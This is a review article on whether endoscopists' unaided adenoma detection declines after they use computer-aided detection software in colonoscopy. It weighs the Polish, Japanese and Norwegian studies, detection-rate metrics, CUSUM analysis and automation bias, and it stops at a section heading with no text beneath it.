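# Do clinicians lose detection skill when AI assistance is withdrawn?

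## Polyp detection, AI assistance and how loss of skill is measured

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that marks suspected lesions on an image while a clinician examines it. Radiologists use it on mammograms. Endoscopists, the doctors who inspect the bowel through a flexible camera, use it to find polyps. CADe often helps clinicians find more lesions while it is running. Its effect on their unaided detection, meaning how well they find lesions without AI, is much less clear.

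Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and the findings conflict. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported that unaided detection fell at four Polish centres in the months after they introduced computer-aided detection (CADe). In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline at a hospital in Yokohama. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) also found none at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. However, the teams did not all count the same thing or measure it at the same point in time.

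### What endoscopists look for and what they miss

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera at its tip through the emptied large bowel to the caecum, the pouch at its far end, and then slowly withdraws it. Most of the searching happens during withdrawal. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* recommends spending at least six minutes on this stage, and preferably eight. *Screening and Surveillance of Colorectal Cancer* notes that colonoscopy is the only screening test that shows the whole colon and also lets doctors remove what they find.

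A polyp is a growth on the bowel lining. An adenoma is a benign polyp that can turn into cancer, usually over years. *Opportunistic colonoscopy in healthy individuals* reports that 70–90% of colorectal cancers develop from adenomas and another 10–20% from serrated polyps, which tend to be flat and hard to see.

Endoscopists miss many polyps. Researchers measure this with tandem colonoscopies, in which the same patient is examined twice in a row, and count the polyps found only the second time. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 such examinations that found a miss rate of 26% for adenomas overall and 34% for flat ones. They also cite estimates that lesions missed at the initial colonoscopy account for 52–57% of the colorectal cancers that appear afterwards.

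Endoscopists miss adenomas in two ways. Some adenomas never come into view because they sit behind a fold, under leftover stool or in a stretch of bowel that has not opened up properly. Others appear on the screen, but the endoscopist does not recognise them. *Adenoma detection in patients undergoing a comprehensive colonoscopy screening* (Raju, Vadyala and colleagues, 2013) lists remedies for both problems: a clean bowel, a cap on the tube for looking behind folds, changes in the patient's position and enough time, as well as a team trained to spot subtle flat lesions. CADe can help only with recognition, but an endoscopist who comes to rely on it could in principle get worse at either bringing adenomas into view or recognising them.

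### The adenoma detection rate

The standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 60 of 200 colonoscopies has an ADR of 30%, whether those 60 patients had one adenoma each or five. Doctors who stop looking hard after the first find therefore do not lower their ADR. Anderson, Rex and colleagues suggest in *Endoscopist Adenoma Per Colonoscopy Detection Rates* that the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy may be a better measure. The European and American endoscopy societies set a minimum ADR of 25%, according to Spadaccini and colleagues.

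When studies disagree, it matters how each one counted detections. Budzyń and colleagues counted cancers along with adenomas and kept incomplete examinations in the denominator. They left out sessile serrated lesions to match the older studies that tie ADR to cancer. This is a drawback because finding serrated polyps also predicts fewer later cancers. *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* reports a 7% reduction for each extra percentage point of detection in the upper colon.

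Norway's registry measures detection without relying on pathology reports. It uses PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The endoscopist estimates the size by eye, comparing the polyp with the forceps or snare. PDR-5 includes serrated lesions but excludes adenomas smaller than 5 mm, so a PDR-5 of 30% is not equivalent to an ADR of 30%.

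ADR also depends on who the patients are and why they are examined. Older people and men have more adenomas, so comparisons between periods have to adjust for age and sex. The standard definition of ADR covers only screening examinations, whereas the Polish and Norwegian studies drew mostly on patients examined because of symptoms or for other non-screening reasons. This difference probably matters less than it seems to. Anderson (2025), in *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR*, reports that a rate based on all examinations predicts later cancer about as well as the screening rate.

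The classic evidence that ADR matters to patients comes from *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), which analysed 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health-care organisation. The doctors' ADRs ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Interval cancers were defined as colorectal cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination. There were 9.8 per 10,000 person-years among patients of the fifth of doctors with the lowest ADRs, and 4.8 among patients of the fifth with the highest. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk in the top group was 0.52 times the risk in the bottom group, and each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk. If the link is causal, a doctor who moved from the bottom group to the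 top might prevent one cancer over ten years for every 213 colonoscopies.

Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, but loss of skill is a change within one doctor. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying such a change in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*. They followed 789 physicians in the Polish screening programme and 485,615 patients, and asked whether patients had fewer colorectal cancers when their physician's ADR rose. Among physicians who started with an ADR below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Above 26% there was no visible difference (23.4 against 22.5), although the margin of error was wide enough to hide a gap of six cancers per 100,000 in either direction. Healio (2025) reported that 73% of the physicians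 started below 26%. Corley and colleagues had found no such threshold, as risk fell in a roughly straight line across the whole range of ADRs.

Neither team looked separately at doctors whose ADR had dropped, so the harm from a fall is inferred from the benefit of a rise. Both studies are also observational, and doctors who improve may differ in other ways from those who do not. The inference is still reasonable, and it is strongest for endoscopists whose ADR is near or below 26%. The examinations in both studies took place before CADe came into routine use, so the link to cancer is based on unaided ADR, the measure at issue here.

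### What the software does

CADe software searches each frame of the video that the endoscopist is watching for anything that resembles a polyp. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* explains that it uses a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise visual patterns from examples, here large collections of colonoscopy images and video on which people have marked the polyps. When a region scores high enough, the system draws a box around it on the live picture. The box is a blue square in the system that *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* tested. Some systems also play a sound.

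The endoscopist then looks at the marked spot and decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. Where no box appears, the endoscopist still has to search, because the software misses some polyps and cannot mark anything the camera has not shown.

Spadaccini and colleagues report that computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 36.7% to 44.7% across 44 randomised trials. However, the private-practice trial, whose endoscopists were highly experienced, found no benefit.

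The software also marks things that are not polyps. A false alarm usually means a second look, and the total delay is small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that withdrawal takes an average of 0.15 to 0.57 minutes longer, or roughly 10 to 35 seconds. A false alarm is more serious when the endoscopist removes something harmless. The same review finds that removals of polyps with no potential to become cancer rise by about 11–39% with CADe. Pedersen and colleagues add that false markings could tire endoscopists, and that some found the sound especially disturbing.

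### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

Deskilling is a decline in a clinician's unaided performance, relative to their own earlier level, that is caused by using AI. For example, an endoscopist with twenty years' experience might have found adenomas in 30% of her patients before her department bought CADe, but now find them in only 25% on days without it because she has got into the habit of waiting for it to mark polyps. The same fall in her ADR would not be deskilling if it happened because her patients were younger or her lists had got longer.

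Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. Berzin and Topol introduced the two terms together, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. The newsletter samirgrovermd gives the example of a trainee who performs nearly all early colonoscopies with CADe switched on. A before-and-after study cannot detect the problem because such a trainee has no earlier skill level to compare against. Researchers would have to compare these trainees with others who learned without the software.

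Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, including its errors and omissions, while the machine is in use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The effect is large, but the study was small and deliberately included a high number of errors. It did not test how those readers would perform a month later with the AI off, though evidence of automation bias is often cited as if it showed this.

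### Three ways to measure the loss

An interleaved design measures unaided work while the same clinicians still use AI in other examinations. In Poland, the processor automatically switched CADe on for some days and off for others. In Yokohama, AI use depended on the room, because the hospital had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy units. Comparing the unaided results with those from before the AI was introduced shows how regular users perform without it, but not how long any deficit lasts. The comparison cannot establish the cause by itself, since patients, workloads and staff may all have changed over the same months. A parallel group of endoscopists who never received the AI would help account for such changes. Endoscopists cannot be blinded because they can see whether the software is on.

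A removal design measures clinicians before, during and after their use of AI. Pedersen and colleagues used this design and asked each endoscopist for at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. It can show whether a deficit outlasts the AI, but it is bad at detecting a brief one, because 100 colonoscopies take time to accumulate and an endoscopist who recovers within the first few weeks will look normal on average. The phases also come in a fixed order, so the effects of AI are mixed with those of ordinary learning. A trainee who would have improved anyway could lose some skill through using AI and still perform as well afterward as before.

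In these two designs, "after AI is withdrawn" can mean either an AI-free day in a department that still uses AI or the permanent removal of AI. Pedersen and colleagues make this distinction between their Norwegian study, which measured detection after CADe had gone, and the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which measured it while CADe was still in use elsewhere on the schedule. A hospital whose system crashes for a day is in the Polish situation, while one that lets its licence lapse is in the Norwegian one, at least after the first weeks. Detection could therefore fall in the first situation but not in the second.

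In a laboratory reading test, clinicians read a fixed set of images for which the researchers already know the right answers. Researchers have more control than they would in a clinic and can plant errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers got only 45.5% of cases right when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. But the AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use do, and no patient depended on the result. A single session like this measures automation bias. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test the same clinicians without AI before and after months of routine AI use. For colonoscopy,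 even repeated reading tests wouldn't measure how well clinicians handle the camera.

The Polish and Norwegian teams both report odds ratios. The odds of a find are the number of examinations with a find divided by the number without, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one period by the odds in another. A fall from finds in 30 of 100 examinations to finds in 25 of 100 gives an odds ratio of 0.78, and no change gives 1. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For inexperienced endoscopists after CADe was withdrawn, Pedersen and colleagues report an interval of 0.79 to 1.34, which is compatible with no change, with odds about a fifth lower and with odds about a third higher.

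## The case that AI use weakens unaided detection

Almost all the evidence from real patients in working clinics that AI use weakens unaided detection comes from the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of November 2024 and found warnings about deskilling in colonoscopy in guidelines and reviews, but no original research measuring it. They argue that endoscopists who use CADe regularly may find adenomas in fewer patients when the software is off. If so, they add, the randomised trials that supported CADe may have overstated its benefit.

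### How the comparison worked

Budzyń and colleagues took their data from ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a trial testing whether CADe improves bowel-cancer screening. In the trial, the processor switches the software on or off automatically according to the date. Four Polish centres took part, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. They also examine patients who have symptoms or need follow-up of earlier polyps. The automatic switch applied to these diagnostic patients too, and the deskilling study used data from their colonoscopies.

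An endoscopist therefore could not save the software for difficult patients or turn it on when tired. But the dates decided who got AI only after the centres had introduced it. The main comparison, between patients examined in autumn 2021 and those examined the following winter, was not randomised. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the article leaves it unclear whether all the unaided patients in the second period were randomly assigned to go without AI.

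The centres installed their AI system, Olympus's ENDO-AID, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the roughly three months before installation with those from the roughly three months after, between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the tool. They also excluded patients with polyps that the endoscopist could not safely sample or remove, inflammatory bowel disease or earlier bowel surgery, and patients referred for a known lesion.

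Nineteen endoscopists remained, sixteen physicians and three surgeons. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. All of them worked in both periods, so staff turnover cannot explain a change. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change within a few months for unrelated reasons.

The endoscopists may have used AI too little for it to weaken their skill. After the run-in, the 19 endoscopists did 734 colonoscopies with AI and 648 without. That is about 39 aided examinations each, on top of those in the run-in and any in the screening programme, which is a short exposure for someone with decades of practice. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Johan Hulleman, who helped lead an experiment on AI help in reading mammograms, is sceptical of the result for a similar reason.

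### What fell and what did not

Before the centres had AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate of 28.4%. After AI was introduced, they did so in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have done so in 184 of those patients, 39 more than they did.

The difference is −6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −10.5 to −1.6. The interval follows from the counts. A proportion *p* measured in *n* examinations has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

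- before AI: 0.284 × 0.716 / 795 = 0.000256
- after AI: 0.224 × 0.776 / 648 = 0.000268

The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, 0.000524. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0229, or 2.29 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, to either side of the unrounded difference of −6.05 points, so it runs from −10.5 to −1.6. A drop of 10.5 points would mean the endoscopists lost more than a third of their detections, but few departments would notice a drop of 1.6 points.

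This calculation treats the 1,443 examinations as independent, although only 19 people performed them. Budzyń and colleagues accounted for this with a logistic regression that gave each endoscopist an individual baseline. The regression estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of finding an adenoma while the others stay fixed. With AI exposure as the only factor, the odds ratio was 0.70. Adjusting for the patient's sex, age group and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, changed it to 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. From a starting ADR of 28.4%, an odds ratio of 0.69 gives an ADR of about 21.5%, so adjustment made the fall slightly larger.

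Budzyń and colleagues point out that men made up 45.4% of the later patients and only 38.0% of the earlier ones, which should have raised the adenoma detection rate. The later patients were also a little younger, with a median age of 59 against 62, which should have lowered it. The comparison is observational, and a near doubling of caseload in the second period is one of several other possible explanations for the drop in detection.

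The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. The interval for this difference of 0.11, from −0.01 to 0.24, just includes no change. Among patients with at least one adenoma found, the average was almost the same, at 1.91 before and 1.92 after. Arithmetically, the whole fall comes from a larger share of patients in whom the endoscopist found nothing (0.284 × 1.91 = 0.54, and 0.224 × 1.92 = 0.43). The endoscopists could still have missed further adenomas after finding the first. Missing a patient's only adenoma removes a count of one from the average among patients with adenomas found and so raises it, while missing a second or third lowers it, and these effects can cancel out.

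Advanced adenomas, usually defined as those that are at least 10 mm or have more abnormal tissue, are the most likely to become cancer. The endoscopists found 0.062 of them per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These results are consistent with the endoscopists missing only smaller, less dangerous growths, but are too imprecise to establish this. The averages correspond to about 49 advanced adenomas in the first period and 41 in the second, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so the true rate could have fallen or risen by almost half.

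Whether a six-point fall would harm patients depends partly on the starting rate. As a group, the 19 endoscopists went from above to below the 26% threshold that Pilonis and colleagues found. That threshold comes from screening patients, while the 19 endoscopists were examining diagnostic patients, so the comparison is rough.

In a December 2025 reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions because spotting them takes more mental effort. Their adenoma detection rate doesn't include these lesions, and nobody has tested this possibility in a trial.

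### Differences between centres and endoscopists

Unaided ADR fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

| Group | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 58/197 (29.4%) | 33/157 (21.0%) | −8.4 (−17.4 to 0.6) |
| Centre 2 | 43/198 (21.7%) | 23/110 (20.9%) | −0.8 (−10.3 to 8.7) |
| Centre 3 | 79/199 (39.7%) | 53/192 (27.6%) | −12.1 (−21.4 to −2.8) |
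| Centre 4 | 46/201 (22.9%) | 36/189 (19.0%) | −3.8 (−11.9 to 4.2) |
| 14 male endoscopists | 148/587 (25.2%) | 106/474 (22.4%) | −2.9 (−8.0 to 2.3) |
| 5 female endoscopists | 78/208 (37.5%) | 39/174 (22.4%) | −15.1 (−24.1 to −6.0) |

The later counts for each centre are the published totals minus the published earlier counts. The intervals for Centres 2 and 4 come from the formula above. The article prints the upper limit for Centre 3 as 2.8, but based on the counts it should be −2.8.

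Only Centre 3 shows a statistically significant fall by itself. ADR also falls at the other three centres combined, from 24.7% to 20.2%, but the interval for that change of −4.5 percentage points runs from −9.5 to 0.6. The overall result is therefore statistically significant only when Centre 3 is included.

The two centres with the highest starting ADRs had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a centre with a modest ADR has less room to fall. They also acknowledge that the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by one closer to the average.

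The same caution applies to the split by sex. The women started 12 percentage points ahead of the men and finished level with them at 22.4%, and they account for about two thirds of the 39 missing finds. But there were only five women, so one or two unusual records could produce much of this pattern. The pattern may also overlap with the result for Centre 3, if several of the women worked there.

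Most endoscopists had a lower unaided ADR after AI arrived, and only four had a higher one. ADR also fell in all five patient groups defined by the reason for the examination, though no group's fall was significant on its own. Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that they had expected a small effect at most. They said that a drop in several centres and most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior."

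This consistency is evidence against a fluke at one clinic. It is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, since anything else that changed at all four centres that winter could produce the same pattern. The figures for individuals are also very noisy, because the average endoscopist did only about 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, told *GI & Hepatology News* that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a sample. His estimate is realistic. With 40 examinations and a true ADR of 28%, the standard error is seven percentage points.

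### Why endoscopists might find less

Budzyń and colleagues assume that people come to rely too much on a decision aid and then bring less motivation, focus and responsibility to the decisions they make alone. Romańczyk compared this to navigation, telling MedPage Today (2025) that people who always use Google Maps can no longer manage with an ordinary map. He gave Michigan Public a more specific explanation, that endoscopists subconsciously wait for the green box and pay less attention to the rest of the picture.

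These explanations are guesses, because the team had not expected the result and so collected no data on its causes (Fortune, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues cite laboratory work in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while CADe was on, but that doesn't show whether they also do so when it is off.

Bhuta reasons that if AI specifically weakens polyp detection, rather than bowel cleaning or the opening of the folds, it must do so by conditioning doctors to pay less attention. Worse bowel preparation does not explain the Polish results, since preparation was adequate in 96.6% of patients before and 96.8% after. But these figures cannot show whether doctors paid less attention or exposed the folds less well. Scope withdrawal time might have helped, because it would have shown a hurried search, but Budzyń and colleagues did not have it.

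### Whether the trials overstate the benefit of AI

The second argument concerns the control arm in randomised trials of computer-aided detection (CADe), where endoscopists work without the software. This arm is supposed to represent ordinary practice. But if the same endoscopists work in both arms, and using the software weakens their unaided detection, they would detect less in the control arm than in ordinary practice. The gap between the arms would then widen even if the software found nothing extra.

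Let *u*₀ be unaided ADR before any exposure to AI, *u*₁ unaided ADR among endoscopists who are using AI on other patients, and *a* their ADR with AI on. Then

*a* − *u*₁ = (*a* − *u*₀) + (*u*₀ − *u*₁)

The trial measures the left side. The first bracket is the hospital's gain in aided examinations from adopting AI, and the second is the deskilling effect.

In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 aided examinations, so *a* is 25.3% and the equation becomes 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. They found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it the previous autumn. After adjustment, the odds ratio for aided examinations compared with those before AI was 0.80, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02, so the fall was not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the months after installation, as researchers would in a trial, would miss this fall and might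 conclude that AI added about three percentage points. That difference between AI-on and AI-off examinations is not statistically significant either. By the formula used earlier, its interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points.

In the journal's news release, reproduced in Scimex's *AI assistance for colonoscopies linked to health professionals' skill loss*, co-author Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo said it "could be the case" that unaided colonoscopy in the trials differs from standard unaided colonoscopy, because AI exposure had affected the endoscopists.

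In the 44 pooled trials, the gain from CADe was eight points. If deskilling had lowered ADR in every control arm by six points, the true gain would be two, though nobody has shown that it did. Zhou considers the hypothesis hard to support without examining each trial's design, in particular whether the endoscopists in the control arm had used AI at all. The length of exposure also matters, because endoscopists who first used CADe at the start of a trial would have had little time to lose skill in its early weeks. Researchers could check this in existing data. If the argument is right, ADR in the control arm should start near the endoscopists' earlier rate and fall as the trial goes on, and it should not fall among endoscopists who never use the software.

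In their reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues add that many observational studies have found no benefit from CADe. Zhou describes one at Stanford, where the endoscopy unit tried another company's system for three months and did not keep it. The ADR was 40.1% with CADe and 41.8% without. Results like these would make sense if ADRs in the trials' control arms were artificially low and the observational studies used comparison patients from before AI arrived, but they would make equal sense if CADe helps less in everyday clinics than in trials.

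The control-arm argument does not add independent support for deskilling, because both claims depend on the same starting figure of 28.4%. If the autumn patients had more adenomas than the winter patients in some way the adjustment missed, the deskilling effect and the hidden flaw in the trials are both smaller than they appear. The ADR with AI on gives some reason to worry about this, because it was below the autumn level. Aided ADR should have risen above that level if AI weakened only unaided work and helped as much as it does in trials. Either the software could not make up for the skill the endoscopists had lost, or something else reduced detection in both groups.

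### Who accepts the case, and how far

The journal published the study with a linked comment by Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London who was not involved in the research. Ahmad makes a stronger claim than Budzyń and colleagues, who conclude that AI exposure "might reduce" unaided ADR and, in their reply, call the study hypothesis-generating. In the extracts that Scimex reproduces, he calls it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", whereas earlier experiments had hinted that behaviour changed for the worse after exposure to AI. He adds that the loss could affect patients' outcomes. Ahmad still expects AI to improve care, and he has declared consultancy fees from Olympus, Medtronic and other companies in the field, so he has no obvious commercial motive to criticise it.

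The loss matters to him because AI needs supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from one period, and it can do worse as conditions change. Even different overhead lighting can impair its performance, he told Rosenbluth in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, a *New York Times* report. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" he asked. On this view, unaided skill matters even in a department where the software never breaks down, because endoscopists have to catch its errors.

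Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, is more cautious. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, she also calls the study the first with real-world data, but says only that the data "might potentially indicate" deskilling. That wording is closer to what an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison can support.

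Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania is most struck by the pattern among strong performers. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, she argues that the best endoscopists gain least from AI and now appear to lose most from exposure to it. If she is right, a department could raise its average detection rate while its best endoscopists get worse at detection. But the finding comes from Centres 1 and 3, where regression to the mean is hardest to exclude. Siddique is also somewhat reassured that cancer detection did not fall, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see. Her reasoning about size is plausible, but the comparison is six cancers against eight, too few to give much reassurance. She adds that the study does not show an effect on deaths.

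Mori told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies of the effect are needed, that people who use AI should know they risk losing some skill, and that no established remedy exists. In *AI Eroded Doctors' Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study*, a news report, he predicted that the effects will "probably be higher" as AI becomes more powerful. Researchers cannot test that prediction with the Polish data, because all four centres used the same system. Mori also co-authored the Norwegian study that found no decline after CADe was withdrawn.

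Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and has written a book on AI in health care, needs less persuading that deskilling happens. He told Lenharo that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals may get worse as they come to depend on AI. His belief rests largely on a general view of people. On a podcast with Alex Smith, he said that humans are very bad at staying constantly vigilant over a tool they have learned to trust, and that "we will de skill over time". The Polish result therefore doesn't surprise him, but his prior expectation adds no evidence that AI caused this particular fall.

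Wachter is much less sure that the loss is important. He told Rosenbluth that the big question is "So what?" and gave the stethoscope as a harmless precedent, since many doctors would now struggle to examine a heart without one. He does see a danger in the present transition, while only some hospitals have AI. A doctor who has grown used to it may move to a hospital without it, and he doubts that individual doctors would notice the decline in their own work.

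## The case that unaided detection holds up or improves

The Polish endoscopists had used AI for about three months at most when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided detection. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital for three years and found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues took AI away from 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who then detected about as much as they had before using it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later found more adenomas on their own than doctors who had learned without it.

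These are the best reasons to doubt that AI use generally weakens unaided detection, but all three studies have limitations. The Japanese and Norwegian studies share one that is hard to overcome, because doctors may improve over time for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement can hide a loss of skill.

### Three years of mixed use in Yokohama

From January 2021 to December 2023, Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital divided patients equally, but not randomly, between endoscopy rooms with and without CADe. The endoscopists worked in both, so they kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, as the Polish endoscopists did, but for about twelve times as long.

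Of 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy, Okumura and colleagues excluded 13,245, including patients with known polyps, inflammatory bowel disease or earlier bowel surgery, emergency cases, and anyone examined by a novice. They then used propensity score matching, which estimates each patient's chance of being examined in an AI room and pairs patients from AI and non-AI rooms whose chances were similar. The matching took into account the reason for the examination, age, sex and the quality of the bowel preparation, according to *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study. Matching left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with CADe. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists examined them.

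The endoscopists found an adenoma in 40.5% of patients with CADe and in 32.4% without it. They also found sessile serrated lesions in more patients with CADe (6.9% against 4.5%). These three-year averages show that CADe helped, but not whether unaided detection rose or fell. The comparison that matters for deskilling is between the unaided patients of 2021 and those of 2023. Matching made patients in the AI rooms resemble patients in the other rooms, but it did not make the unaided patients resemble each other across years.

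To look for a trend, the team split the endoscopists into high detectors, whose ADR before CADe arrived was at least 25%, and low detectors, whose ADR was below that. They then tracked each group using cumulative summation (CUSUM).

### How cumulative summation works

CUSUM is a running score that shows whether someone's success rate is above or below a chosen standard. The usual formulas appear in *Learning curve of i-gel insertion in novices using a cumulative sum analysis*, a study of beginners learning to place a device that keeps the airway open. To use them, a researcher picks an acceptable failure rate, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. In colonoscopy, an examination counts as a failure if the endoscopist finds no adenoma, even if the patient has none.

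Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ADR of 30% is acceptable and one of 20% is not. Then *p*₀ is 0.7, *p*₁ is 0.8, and

- *P* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134
- *Q* = ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)] = ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405
- *s* = *Q*/(*P* + *Q*) = 0.75

The score starts at zero. Each examination that finds an adenoma lowers it by *s* (0.75), and each one that doesn't raises it by 1 − *s* (0.25). If an endoscopist does five colonoscopies and finds an adenoma only in the third, the score goes 0.25, 0.50, −0.25, 0, 0.25. Over many examinations, the score stays level if the ADR is 25%, falls if it is higher and rises if it is lower.

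The researcher also draws two decision limits. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, they lie ln(0.95/0.05)/(*P* + *Q*), or 5.5 points, above and below zero. A score that falls below the lower limit indicates acceptable performance, and one that rises above the upper limit indicates unacceptable performance. A score that stays between the limits supports neither conclusion. *Learning Curve of Ultrasound-Guided Percutaneous Needle Biopsy for Pleural Lesions*, which used the same method on biopsies of the membrane around the lungs, calls that outcome "inconclusive".

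In Yokohama, the high detectors' score for unaided examinations fell below the acceptable line, while the low detectors' score stayed between the limits. Okumura and colleagues concluded that high detectors maintained a higher ADR, low detectors did not change significantly, and unaided detection did not decline over time.

For the high detectors, this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because CUSUM compares endoscopists with a fixed standard, whereas deskilling is a fall from their own earlier level. In the example above, an endoscopist with an ADR of 40% lowers the score by 7.5 points over 50 colonoscopies. If AI use cut that ADR to 34%, the score would still fall by 4.5 points every 50 colonoscopies, and the chart would still indicate good performance. The drop in ADR would appear only as a gentler slope. Misawa and colleagues inferred an accelerated learning curve from points below the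 acceptable line, but such points show only that the high detectors beat the standard, not that they kept up their earlier rate. How large a fall could go unnoticed depends on the two rates the team chose.

The low detectors' result is compatible with either no change or a modest fall. An endoscopist in the example whose ADR dropped to 20% would need, on average, more than 100 colonoscopies to reach the upper limit. The 53 Yokohama endoscopists averaged only about 44 matched unaided colonoscopies each over the three years. The scores therefore presumably describe pooled groups, whose results a few busy endoscopists could strongly influence.

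### Whether ordinary improvement could hide a loss

Pedersen and colleagues call this problem the "time effect" and raise it as an objection to the Yokohama result, which covers three years of ordinary practice. The hospital's endoscopists worked both with and without CADe, so there was no parallel group to show what would have happened without it.

Okumura and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding novices, who have the most left to learn. It is also unclear how much trained endoscopists improve without intervention. Orzeszko and colleagues cite work by van Doorn and colleagues in which trainees' ADRs varied widely and did not improve after training. If that is typical, there was little natural improvement in Yokohama to hide a loss of skill. But Pilonis and colleagues found that some trained endoscopists in the Polish screening programme did improve, so the objection still has some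 force. The Japanese data would probably have revealed a collapse in unaided detection, but could easily have missed a fall of a few points that was partly offset by practice.

Sinonquel (2025) is more confident in *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial that calls the study "the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists". He thinks CADe can teach proficient endoscopists something they retain when it is off, but that weaker ones also need structured feedback. He compares the software to a GPS, which can plot the best route but only helps someone who can drive. Romańczyk, of the Polish team, used almost the same comparison to explain how people lose a skill.

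Sinonquel is confident partly because he believes CUSUM is independent of sample size. The score can be updated after every examination, but it needs many examinations to reach a limit. He also contrasts the Japanese result with a Polish one, which he misdescribes. He writes that ADR fell after CADe was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish centres were still using CADe and all 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. He rightly cautions that the Japanese data come from one hospital, that the endoscopists were not beginners, and that the research team included developers of the CADe system. He makes his reassurance conditional on other centres reproducing the result.

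### The dispute over cancers

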